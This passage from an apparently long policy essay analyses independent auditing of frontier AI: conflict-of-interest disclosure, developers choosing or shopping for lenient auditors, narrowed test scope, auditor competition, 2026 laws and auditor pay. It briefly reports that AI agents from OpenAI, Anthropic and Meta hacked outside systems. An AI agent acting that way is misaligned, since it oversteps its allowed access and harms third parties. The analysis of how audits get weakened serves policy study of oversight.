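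If the public knows that the auditor is lenient, it estimates safety at only 0.18 when the auditor publishes nothing. The auditor then hides only results below 0.18, so the public sees more evidence than it would without disclosure. But when the auditor has no result to publish, the best estimate would be 0.50, and the public's estimate is far too low.

| Size of the leaning | Variance removed, direction hidden | Variance removed, direction known |
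|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.09 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.12 | 90% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 71% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 87% |

Disclosing an auditor's bias reduces what the public learns if the bias is below a threshold, which is 0.14 in this example. The threshold rises to 0.23 if the auditor has nothing to publish in half of its audits. Disclosure is therefore most likely to do harm when the bias is small and the auditor seldom has a result to publish. If the auditor always has a result, disclosure helps.

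If the two directions of bias are equally likely, the public loses at most about 9 percentage points from disclosure in this model but can gain almost 50. This is a strong argument for disclosing large conflicts of interest when an audit consists mainly of test results. The argument is much weaker when the audit gives an overall opinion, because the same disclosure can then destroy most of the information.

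Auditors have no reason to welcome mandatory disclosure in either model. Li and Liu find that an expert who does not yet know the facts always prefers to keep its bias hidden. An auditor that opposes mandatory disclosure may be protecting its own influence, even when hiding its bias would also benefit the public.

### What people do when advisers disclose a conflict

These models assume that readers and auditors calculate correctly. In experiments, disclosure has sometimes failed for more ordinary reasons.

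Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which participants estimated the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers with better information about the jars suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and only some of these had to disclose their incentive.

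Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the same pattern in a later study in which participants estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh with help from advisers who knew the prices of comparable houses.

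Follow-up studies suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount what they said, though a smaller group exaggerated less because they feared that listeners would notice. Participants also considered it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned. An auditor might similarly feel that once it has listed its ties, readers are responsible for correcting for its bias.

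#### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can make people more likely to follow bad advice. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers received a die roll of their own only if the participant chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it.

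Participants who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable refusing. Refusing could look like accusing the adviser of corruption. The effect was much weaker when an outside source secretly told participants about the conflict, so the pressure came from common knowledge of the conflict rather than from knowledge alone. Participants also resisted bad advice more often if they had time to think or could decide in private.

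Most readers of AI audits will never meet the auditor, so they should feel little of this pressure. It could affect a regulator who works with the same evaluators every month, or a developer's safety team that knows them socially. Such readers could study the report and reach a decision before discussing it with the auditor.

#### Hidden conflicts can distort unbiased advice

Chung and Harbaugh found better results for disclosure in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. They recruited 80 students at Indiana University for four sessions. In each session, ten "consultants" recommended one of two projects, A or B, to ten "clients", who could accept the advice or take an alternative. A client earned $10 by choosing the better project and nothing by choosing the worse one. The alternative paid between $0 and $10, and only the client knew the amount.

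Unbiased consultants earned $8 if the client accepted either project, and biased ones earned $10 for A and $5 for B. Neither type earned anything if the client took the alternative. The table shows how often consultants made false recommendations in the last five of the ten rounds.

| Consultant | Recommends A when B is better | Recommends B when A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, and clients know it | 11% | 10% |
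| Biased towards A, and clients know it | 41% | 13% |
| Biased towards A, but clients are unsure | 56% | 19% |
| Unbiased, but clients are unsure | 13% | 51% |

Unbiased consultants had the most to lose from clients' uncertainty about who was biased. Clients were suspicious of recommendations for A, so unbiased consultants often recommended B even when A was better. Morris predicted this behaviour for advisers who fear looking biased.

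The rates imply that a recommendation pointed to the better project about 66% of the time when clients were unsure about the consultant's interests. Disclosing those interests would have raised the figure to about 81% if half of the consultants had been biased and half unbiased.

Clients still had trouble using the information. When they knew the consultant was biased, they accepted only 45% of the recommendations for A, although accepting 68% would have maximized their average earnings. When they were unsure whether the consultant was biased, they accepted 72% of the recommendations for B, slightly more than the 66% that would have been best. They apparently didn't realize that their uncertainty gave unbiased consultants a reason to mislead them.

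The experiment tested a different kind of uncertainty from Li and Madarász's, so it doesn't contradict their result, which is strongest when the possible biases run in opposite directions and can cancel out. Chung and Harbaugh's consultants were either unbiased or biased towards A, so clients always had a reason to suspect a recommendation of A. Some of the extra lying by biased consultants may also come from practice, since every group played the rounds with known bias first.

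#### Studies in which disclosure changes little

Some people ignore disclosures. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients expressed little or no worry about the financial ties that cancer researchers or their institutions might have with drug companies. In one of the group's experiments, participants who heard a single piece of biased advice took it almost at face value, whether or not the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest.

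Study participants gave biased advice less weight when they could compare it with unbiased advice, but only if they received both at the same time, they knew which was biased, and the bias was obvious from the advice itself. Readers of an AI audit usually have no unbiased audit to compare it with, because few outsiders get comparable access to the same model.

Reputation might restrain advisers in ways that a one-off experiment misses. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can worsen bias, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

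### How well these experiments represent AI auditing

Students in laboratory experiments are poor substitutes for professional auditors in some respects. They advise strangers about small sums, and nobody can trace a lie back to them. An audit organization signs its reports and expects to publish more, so it has more to lose by exaggerating openly. But it also has more time to learn how readers respond, and more money may depend on the result. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but they don't show how often it will in AI auditing.

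Insurers are also probably better than ordinary users at allowing for an auditor's known tie to a developer, just as large investors did better than small ones in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's study. Regulators may have the expertise but few chances to learn from experience. The clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment saw the outcome of every round, but a regulator may never find out whether an auditor's opinion about catastrophic risk was right.

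Several of the models use salespeople as examples, but an auditor's bias is also harder to measure than a salesperson's. Everyone knows that a salesperson wants a sale, and the commission rate shows how much the salesperson gains from it. An auditor's interests can include future access, friendships and beliefs about AI, which have no comparable measure.

### FrontierMath and funding that readers learned about late

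OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems created by the research organization Epoch AI. The funding became widely known only after results on the benchmark had been released. Until then, readers who assumed Epoch AI had no financial ties to developers had no reason to account for such ties when interpreting the results.

The theoretical advantage of a hidden bias doesn't apply to these readers, because many of them had no reason to suspect any bias and so weren't weighing a lenient one against a strict one. A developer's funding also gives an auditor a predictable incentive to please that developer, so a strict bias was not as likely as a lenient one.

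The late disclosure doesn't show that any score was wrong. A benchmark score is closer to a checkable finding than to an opinion, and subtracting points because of the funding would have been arbitrary. Earlier disclosure would have been more useful for prompting readers to ask, before relying on the scores, whether OpenAI had seen the problems and whether it had any influence over the choice of problems or the publication of results.

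Late disclosure also harms evaluators with nothing to disclose, because readers can't distinguish them from evaluators that are hiding a tie. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluators have a serious tie to a developer, and half of those 20 reveal it voluntarily. Of the 90 that report no tie, 10 have one, so a reader should assign each an 11% chance of hiding one. If a rule gets 19 of the 20 to disclose in time, only one of the remaining 81 is hiding a tie, and the chance falls to about 1%.

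### Why readers disagree about METR's leaning

METR has disclosed several of its own ties, but readers still disagree about which way it leans. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic employees and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

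METR's answer addresses only part of the criticism. An organization can refuse a company's money and still have donors who invest in that company, or employees whose friends work there. But such ties don't show that they changed any of METR's verdicts. METR's critics and defenders can agree on every disclosed fact and still disagree about how much the ties matter.

Readers may even disagree about the direction of an auditor's bias. Ties to Anthropic's investors could make METR lenient towards Anthropic and strict towards its competitors. METR's need for access encourages leniency towards every developer that provides it, while a strong belief that AI is dangerous would encourage strictness towards all of them. One reader could therefore see a critical report on OpenAI as favouritism towards Anthropic, while another, who had expected METR to protect its access, could see it as courageous.

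Suppose half of METR's readers are sure that it leans 0.12 towards leniency, and the other half are sure that it leans 0.12 towards strictness. When METR reports a safety of 0.60, the first group estimates 0.48 and the second 0.72. The average estimate is still 0.60, so METR has no reason to exaggerate further, just as when the direction of its bias is hidden. But if one group is right, the other is wrong by 0.24, and if METR reports the truth, both are wrong by 0.12. Another report of the same kind would leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

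In Li and Madarász's model, the disclosure rule reveals the auditor's bias itself, but a real rule reveals ties from which each reader has to infer the bias. This is the main difference between disclosure in the models and in practice. If readers start with different views about what a tie to Anthropic's investors implies, a longer list of ties may give each side more support for the view it already holds.

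In a public letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The minimum requirements that The Straits Times quotes from the letter match the AI Evaluator Forum's rules on ownership, other business and rewards. These requirements would not settle the dispute either, because an evaluator could meet all of them and still have the personal and investor ties that Sacks objects to.

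### When a disclosure rule such as AEF-1's helps

Because AEF-1 asks evaluators about their conflicts of interest, it is most useful for ties that are large, easy to verify and clear in which way they bias the audit. One example is a shareholding in the audited developer. Few readers will dispute that it encourages leniency, and checking the records could expose a false answer. The evaluator may also sell the shares before the audit rather than explain them in the report, which would help even readers who never look at the disclosure.

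The disclosure rule is also more useful for audits that report many checkable results. Readers who know that an auditor is lenient can be suspicious of unexplained gaps in the results, which gives the auditor a reason to fill them. If the report is mostly an overall opinion, knowing the bias can instead lead readers to discount the opinion, the auditor to exaggerate in response, and readers to discount it further. Even then, disclosure may be worthwhile if readers would otherwise assume that the auditor was unbiased, or if unbiased auditors would otherwise distort their advice to avoid suspicion.

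Even one gap in the disclosure rule can make reports of no conflict less reliable. AEF-1's checklist omits talks about a future job with the developer. Suppose again that 20 of 100 evaluators have serious ties, that 5 of those ties fall outside the checklist, and that everyone answers truthfully. Then 85 evaluators report no conflict, but 5 of them (about 6%) have one. Without the gap, that share would be zero. Adding a question about job offers and negotiations within the past year would close the gap with almost no extra work.

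Readers should see the disclosure before the results, so that they can ask about access and publication rights while the evaluator can still change the terms. They would also benefit from knowing how much each tie is worth to the evaluator, because the threshold at which disclosure becomes helpful depends on the size of the bias as well as its direction. A "Yes" to a question about financial ties could mean a few hundred dollars or most of an organization's income.

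Disclosure cannot make a strongly biased opinion informative. In the cheap-talk model, an opinion with a known bias of 0.25 or more conveys nothing, so truthful disclosure can at most stop readers from relying on it. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that disclosure should not replace more effective measures, such as eliminating the conflict of interest. For an auditor with a large stake in the developer, that means giving up the stake or leaving the audit to someone else.

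## Who selects the auditor and sets the test

Replacing a conflicted auditor helps only if whoever picks the replacement wants an accurate verdict. Frontier developers mostly pick their own auditors. Even when the auditors' biases are common knowledge and readers can allow for them, the developer chooses an auditor with those readers in mind, and can leave them with a verdict that is truthful and informative but of no use to them.

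### Choosing an auditor amounts to choosing a test

To a rational reader, all that matters about an auditor whose bias is known is the share of safe systems it passes and the share of dangerous systems it passes. A laboratory test can be described by the same two rates, so a developer that chooses among auditors is choosing among tests. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out which test someone in the developer's position would want. In their model, nobody lies, the developer commits to a test before it knows the result, and the public sees the result whatever it is.

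Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are safe and 300 are dangerous, and the public accepts a system only if it is at least 90% sure the system is safe. Without an audit, the public is only 70% sure of each system, so it refuses them all.

1. The developer gains nothing when a safe system fails, so its best test passes all 700 safe systems.
2. Let x be the share of dangerous systems that pass. After a pass, the probability that a system is safe is 700 / (700 + 300x).
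3. The developer wants x to be as large as possible without pushing this probability below 90%. Setting it equal to 0.9 gives x = 0.26.
4. The test therefore passes 778 systems, of which 78 are dangerous.

This verdict is informative, since a pass raises the probability of safety from 70% to 90% and a fail proves that the system is dangerous. Yet the public is no better off than if it had refused every system. At a 90% threshold, accepting one dangerous system is as bad as refusing nine safe ones. If the public refuses all 1,000 systems, it wrongly refuses 700 safe ones. If it follows the test, it accepts about 78 dangerous ones, which is equally bad (77.8 × 9 ≈ 700). A perfect test would prevent both errors, and the developer would still get 700 systems accepted.

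In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor gets 60% of the defendants convicted, even though the judge reasons correctly and sees every result.

Developers usually can't order a test with the exact error rates they want, so they choose among existing auditors. Developers in this position want the most lenient auditor that the public will still believe. With the error rates used earlier, a pass from the lenient auditor makes the public only 79% sure that a system is safe, so the developer gains nothing by hiring it. A pass from the neutral auditor makes the public 92% sure, and a pass from the strict one 99%. The developer hires the neutral auditor because it passes 725 systems, while the strict one passes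 426. The public then loses 575, compared with 334 under the strict auditor.

That limit disappears if readers mistake the lenient auditor for the neutral one. The developer then hires the lenient auditor, and the public accepts 873 systems, including 180 dangerous ones. This gives the public a loss of 1,627, more than twice what it would lose by refusing every system.

The public can also reduce its loss by committing to a higher standard than it would otherwise require. Suppose the law requires 95% confidence, although the public would accept 90%. The neutral auditor's pass is no longer enough, so the developer has to hire the strict auditor, and the public's loss falls from 575 to 334. A 99% standard would be too high, because even the strict auditor's pass gives only 98.6% confidence. The public would then refuse everything, and its loss would return to 700.

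### Changing the test without changing the auditor

A developer can also keep a strict auditor but narrow the scope of the audit. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control who does the testing, who pays, what evaluators assess and how the public hears about it. Suppose that half of the dangerous systems are dangerous for a reason outside the agreed scope, and that the strict auditor passes those systems as often as it passes safe ones. It then passes 31% of dangerous systems instead of 2%. A reader who overlooks the narrow scope will be 99% sure that a system it passes is safe, when they should be only 82% sure.

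A company can even use a critic's test. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" by the methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had gathered its photographs. Accuracy mattered too, but Clearview had been taken to court over the photographs.

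The threshold for failing is also part of the test. Anthropic proposed a draft bill to Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An auditor who applied that threshold correctly would not flag smaller harms, however common.

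Public bodies can choose the wrong test even when they have no wish to please a company. Raji and colleagues write that until 2019 the US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. When it measured this, it found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

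Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs before testing starts, and record and justify any later change. A separate oversight body would judge whether the auditor's requests for information were proportionate. The auditor could also return a verdict of insufficient evidence, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding what the auditor needed. Readers could then see that a test had been narrowed, but they would still have to judge how much the missing part mattered.

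### Publishing the most favourable of several reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the public sees the result of the chosen test. Opinion shopping breaks that assumption because the client either collects several opinions and publishes only the one it likes best, or consults several auditors and hires the one most likely to give a favorable opinion.

Suppose again that 10% of systems are dangerous and that each auditor is neutral, passing 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. A developer commissions three independent reports and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. A safe system almost always gets one. A dangerous system fails all three times with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so it gets at least one pass with probability 0.488. The chance that a system with a published pass is dangerous is therefore:

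0.1 × 0.488 / (0.1 × 0.488 + 0.9 × 0.9999) = 5.1%

| Reports commissioned | Safe systems with a pass to publish | Dangerous systems with a pass to publish | Chance of danger after a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 49% | 5.1% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 9.0% |

Each of the three auditors is neutral and honest, but together they have the same effect as one lenient auditor. A reader who doesn't know about the other two reports will estimate the risk at 2.3%, less than half the true figure. With ten reports, a pass gives almost no information about safety.

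Suspicion of shopping also hurts developers that don't shop. A public that accepts a risk of at most 4% should accept a system after a single honest pass, but should refuse the system if it thinks the pass is the best of three. The public can't tell these cases apart from the published report, so an honest developer would benefit from a public register that lists each audit before it begins.

The calculation assumes that the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all run the same tests, a dangerous system that passes one audit will probably pass the others, and a second or third report gives the developer little extra chance of a favourable result.

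In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled when sellers of securities have reason to shop for credit ratings. Every agency in their model gives an unbiased estimate. The agencies nearly agree about simple securities, so sellers gain too little from shopping to bother. When a security is complex, the estimates differ enough that sellers do shop, which makes the published ratings systematically too favourable, and more so when there are more agencies.

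If auditors' errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of three safety estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, picking the highest of three would overstate safety by about 0.02 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and by about 0.08 if they have a standard deviation of 0.10.

Frontier AI systems are closer to the complex securities. METR's first assessment under its new access to Anthropic rested on evidence that METR thought was open to several interpretations, so another auditor could honestly have reached a more favourable conclusion. But shopping for a favourable auditor is harder when few organizations can carry out such an audit and each would need weeks of access. It is much easier for short tests through an API, which many more evaluators can run.

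### Competition among auditors

Companies can shop for a favourable audit even when every auditor is honest, but shopping also gives auditors a reason to become lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) models this with rating agencies that can inflate ratings to win business, issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, a market with two agencies can work less well than a market with one, because an issuer unhappy with one agency's rating can take its business to the other. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and a failure is less likely to expose the inflation. Among other remedies, Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring agencies to publish every rating they produce.

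*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives a reason to want competition among certifiers. Suppose a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the developer knows it, and the developer's income equals the safety readers expect. A single certifier sets a fee and announces how much it will reveal. If it reveals exact scores, its most profitable fee is 0.25. Only developers whose systems score above 0.5 buy, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per developer in the market. If it gives every applicant the same certificate, readers may assume that a system without one has a safety of 0. Every developer will then pay up to 0.5 for a certificate that contains no information.

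A second certifier can undercut one that withholds scores by offering to reveal them for a lower fee, which attracts the developers with the safest systems. Lizzeri showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

The two models reach different conclusions because their readers behave differently. Lizzeri's readers know each certifier's rule and assume the worst about a developer without a certificate. Some investors in Bolton and colleagues' model take the ratings they see at face value and never learn about those the issuer turned down. Bolton and colleagues' model is the better guide to AI auditing at present, because developers can keep audits secret and people in disclosure experiments infer too little when information is withheld.

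#### Credit ratings and car exhausts

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied how ratings changed as Fitch grew to challenge the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later attributed the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings to unobserved differences between industries.

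Vehicle inspections provide evidence on a much larger scale. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests by more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers wanted a pass, and the exhaust mostly harmed other people.

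New York licensed these facilities and set the emissions standard, but this did not prevent leniency. The state also restricted what the facilities could charge, which left them fewer legitimate ways to compete. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A frontier auditor depends on a handful of clients, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing a motorist hurts a garage. But outsiders scrutinize a frontier audit much more closely than a single exhaust test.

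### Selection by developer, government, lot or licensed list

The example with 700 safe systems in 1,000 can also be used to compare ways of choosing the auditor. The figures assume that readers know the chosen auditor's leaning and accept a system when they are at least 90% confident it is safe.

| Who chooses | Auditor | Systems accepted | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no audit) | None | 0 | 700 |
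| Developer, free to design any test | Made to order | 778 | 700 |
| Developer, from the three auditors | Neutral | 725 | 575 |
| Lot among all three | Any, with equal odds | 384 on average | 536 on average |
| Developer, from a licensed list without the lenient auditor | Neutral | 725 | 575 |
| Lot among the neutral and strict auditors | Either, with equal odds | 576 on average | 455 on average |
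| Government that shares the public's aims | Strict | 426 | 334 |

A licensed list has no effect here if the developer still chooses from it, because the developer would not have hired a lenient auditor anyway. The list helps when readers can't tell auditors apart, because it stops the developer from passing off a lenient auditor as a neutral one. It also improves a lottery by keeping lenient auditors out of the draw.

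The table doesn't show how the selection method could change auditors' behaviour. An auditor assigned by lottery can't win clients by being lenient, so it may make fewer errors over time. In an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, random assignment was part of a package of reforms that made auditors' reports more accurate. But a lottery could assign a biology specialist to examine a company's cyber defences, so it would need a separate pool of auditors for each skill.

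Government selection has the lowest loss only if the government wants what the public wants. Officials may favour a domestic industry or fear blame for an accident, and either would bias them. A new administration could also have a different bias from the last.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American audit regimes to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

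On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Stein and colleagues compared how existing regimes divide the work but did not measure which regimes produce accurate audits, so their comparison shows only what governments have thought appropriate.

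### Who chooses under the laws and pledges of 2025 and 2026

American states have begun to decide who may audit AI, but in the main arrangements now in place the company still picks the auditor.

| Arrangement | Must developers have an audit? | Who decides which auditors qualify? | Who picks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Developer |
| California AB 1405 | No | Agency keeps a register; the law sets independence rules | Developer or other client |
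| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No designated authority | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Signatories, with exceptions | Developer, by the code's criteria | Developer |
| White House accord | Only as a voluntary pledge | No licensing authority | Developer |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets an organization apply to the state for the title of independent verification organization if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these auditors must register from January 2029. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client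 within the past 12 months.

AB 1405 also bans an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". A broad reading could include the fear of losing access, which affects almost every evaluator of frontier models, but a narrow one would not. To register, an auditor mostly has to supply information about its services and procedures, so registration alone won't keep many lenient auditors out.

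Neither law obliges a developer to commission an audit, though Mondaq notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Similarly, under a Connecticut pilot scheme with up to five state-approved verifiers, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Such rewards lead more developers to seek audits, but they also give developers more reason to look for an auditor that will pass them.

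Illinois took the opposite approach to California. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual catastrophic-risk audit by a "competent" and "financially independent" auditor, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that designates auditors. A developer could therefore hire the most lenient firm that meets those two conditions. Two federal proposals would have a government body license the verifiers. One of them, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by a verifier licensed through the Department of Commerce.

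The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies that sign its safety chapter to appoint qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It excuses them if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. A developer that has chosen a lenient evaluator therefore runs some risk that a publicly appointed one will contradict that evaluator's findings.

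The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives the public less to rely on. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes an auditor can find another.

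### Freedman and Scholl on licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for licensed private regulators. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them.

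Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out a plan in which the government decides what outcomes an AI system has to achieve, and licensed expert organizations compete to verify whether it does. Developers opt in because they gain a trusted signal and a clearer legal position. Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. The plan also gives the technical work to specialists who have a commercial reason to improve their methods, which matters because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks.

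The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the verifiers would instead compete by being fast and cheap, while applying the least demanding rules the government allowed. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval. A bank whose loans did not get the top rating from one agency could take them to a more lenient competitor, and an agency that refused to give such ratings would have lost its share of a booming market.

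Freedman's supporters could reply that customers will want a trustworthy verifier. Scholl accepts that buyers often favour strict standards, since nobody wants a building that burns down. But he doubts that all buyers of AI systems would, because much of the harm from a dangerous system falls on other people. In the earlier example, if customers bear only part of the harm and accept a system at 75% confidence, a pass from the lenient auditor is enough for them. The developer then hires that auditor and sells 873 systems, 180 of them dangerous.

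The New York inspections support Scholl on the main point. Licensed inspectors working to a government standard became more lenient when they had to compete for customers who wanted a pass. Freedman answers that the state can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but the state would first have to detect the leniency. That is much harder when the verifier is assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe than when it is testing a car's exhaust, because an official can quickly repeat an exhaust test.

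Scholl is less convincing on what to do instead. He mentions random assignment, which reformers discussed for credit ratings, but concedes that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in Freedman's plan. A state could keep some competition by giving verifiers more places in the lottery if they found faults that others had missed. This would reward better methods without letting developers reward leniency, though the state would still need some way to confirm the faults. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes leaving out certification altogether and requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

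Freedman's plan avoids compulsion, which has its own drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when organizations commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, they tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked for proposals within two months to strengthen the new laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order raised the possibility of placing a verification organization inside each frontier company. Newsom also asked about checking companies' safety documents against standards that such an organization deemed adequate, which would have let the auditor approve its own test.

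California's report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise.

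The report is more tentative about selection. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report suggests that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure, provided developers couldn't veto the choice.

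Hadfield, who is committed to a competitive market of verifiers, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. That commitment could have led Hadfield to resist state assignment, so its appearance in the report is mild evidence that the case for it is strong. The evidence is only mild because a state agency wrote the report and the other three experts may have pressed for the idea.

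The plan would also give the state some protection against a developer that controls what the public sees. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says that developers would have to give licensed evaluators whatever information and contact with staff their work required, and that state officials would see the findings without redactions. The company would bear the burden of proof. If it couldn't show that it met the standards, a court could require it to do so before developing models further. A developer would then gain less from a narrow test, because questions the test left open would count against the developer.

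None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin says an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has endorsed standards and independent verification. The executive order has brought forward work on the existing laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organizations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the auditor register. The supply of auditors may be more limiting than the schedule. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier company in depth, so officials with the power to assign them would at first have few to choose from.

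## How auditors are paid

A state that assigns auditors to developers still has to decide who pays the auditors. Pay biases auditors whenever they expect one verdict to earn them more than another. This can happen even if the contract sets a fixed fee or the developer pays nothing.

### How much a verdict is worth to the auditor

A contingent fee depends on the verdict. If a developer pays $1 million for a pass and nothing for a fail, the auditor gains $1 million by being lenient. A bounty for each fault instead rewards the auditor for counting doubtful cases as faults. Kalkar and colleagues would ban both kinds of payment.

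Under a flat fee, the auditor earns the same from the current contract whatever it reports. But the verdict may affect its later business with the developer, and the extra income it can expect from a pass is then:

V × (chance of keeping the later business after a pass − chance of keeping it after a fail)

Here V is the profit from that later business. Suppose future audits would bring a profit of $5 million, and the auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the work after a pass but a 70% chance after a fail. A pass is then worth $1 million more to the auditor than a fail, as much as the contingent fee above. If the auditor also earns $50 million from consulting for the developer, a fail that lowers its chance of keeping that work by two percentage points costs it another $1 million. Large amounts of other business can therefore bias an auditor even if the developer would almost never retaliate.

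The formula also applies to donors. Suppose a foundation is 80% likely to renew a $10 million grant if the auditor reports serious dangers, and 70% likely if the auditor reports slight ones. Reporting slight dangers then costs the auditor an expected $1 million, which gives it a reason to be strict.

| Source of income | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Fee contingent on a pass | Lenient |
| Bounty for each fault | Strict |
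| Flat fee from the developer, with no later business | Little from the money itself |
| Flat fee, with hope of repeat or other business | Lenient |
| Pool that developers pay into | Little towards any one developer, but possibly lenient towards the industry |
| Government budget | Towards the wishes of whoever sets the budget |
| Philanthropy | Towards the donors' convictions, which are often strict |

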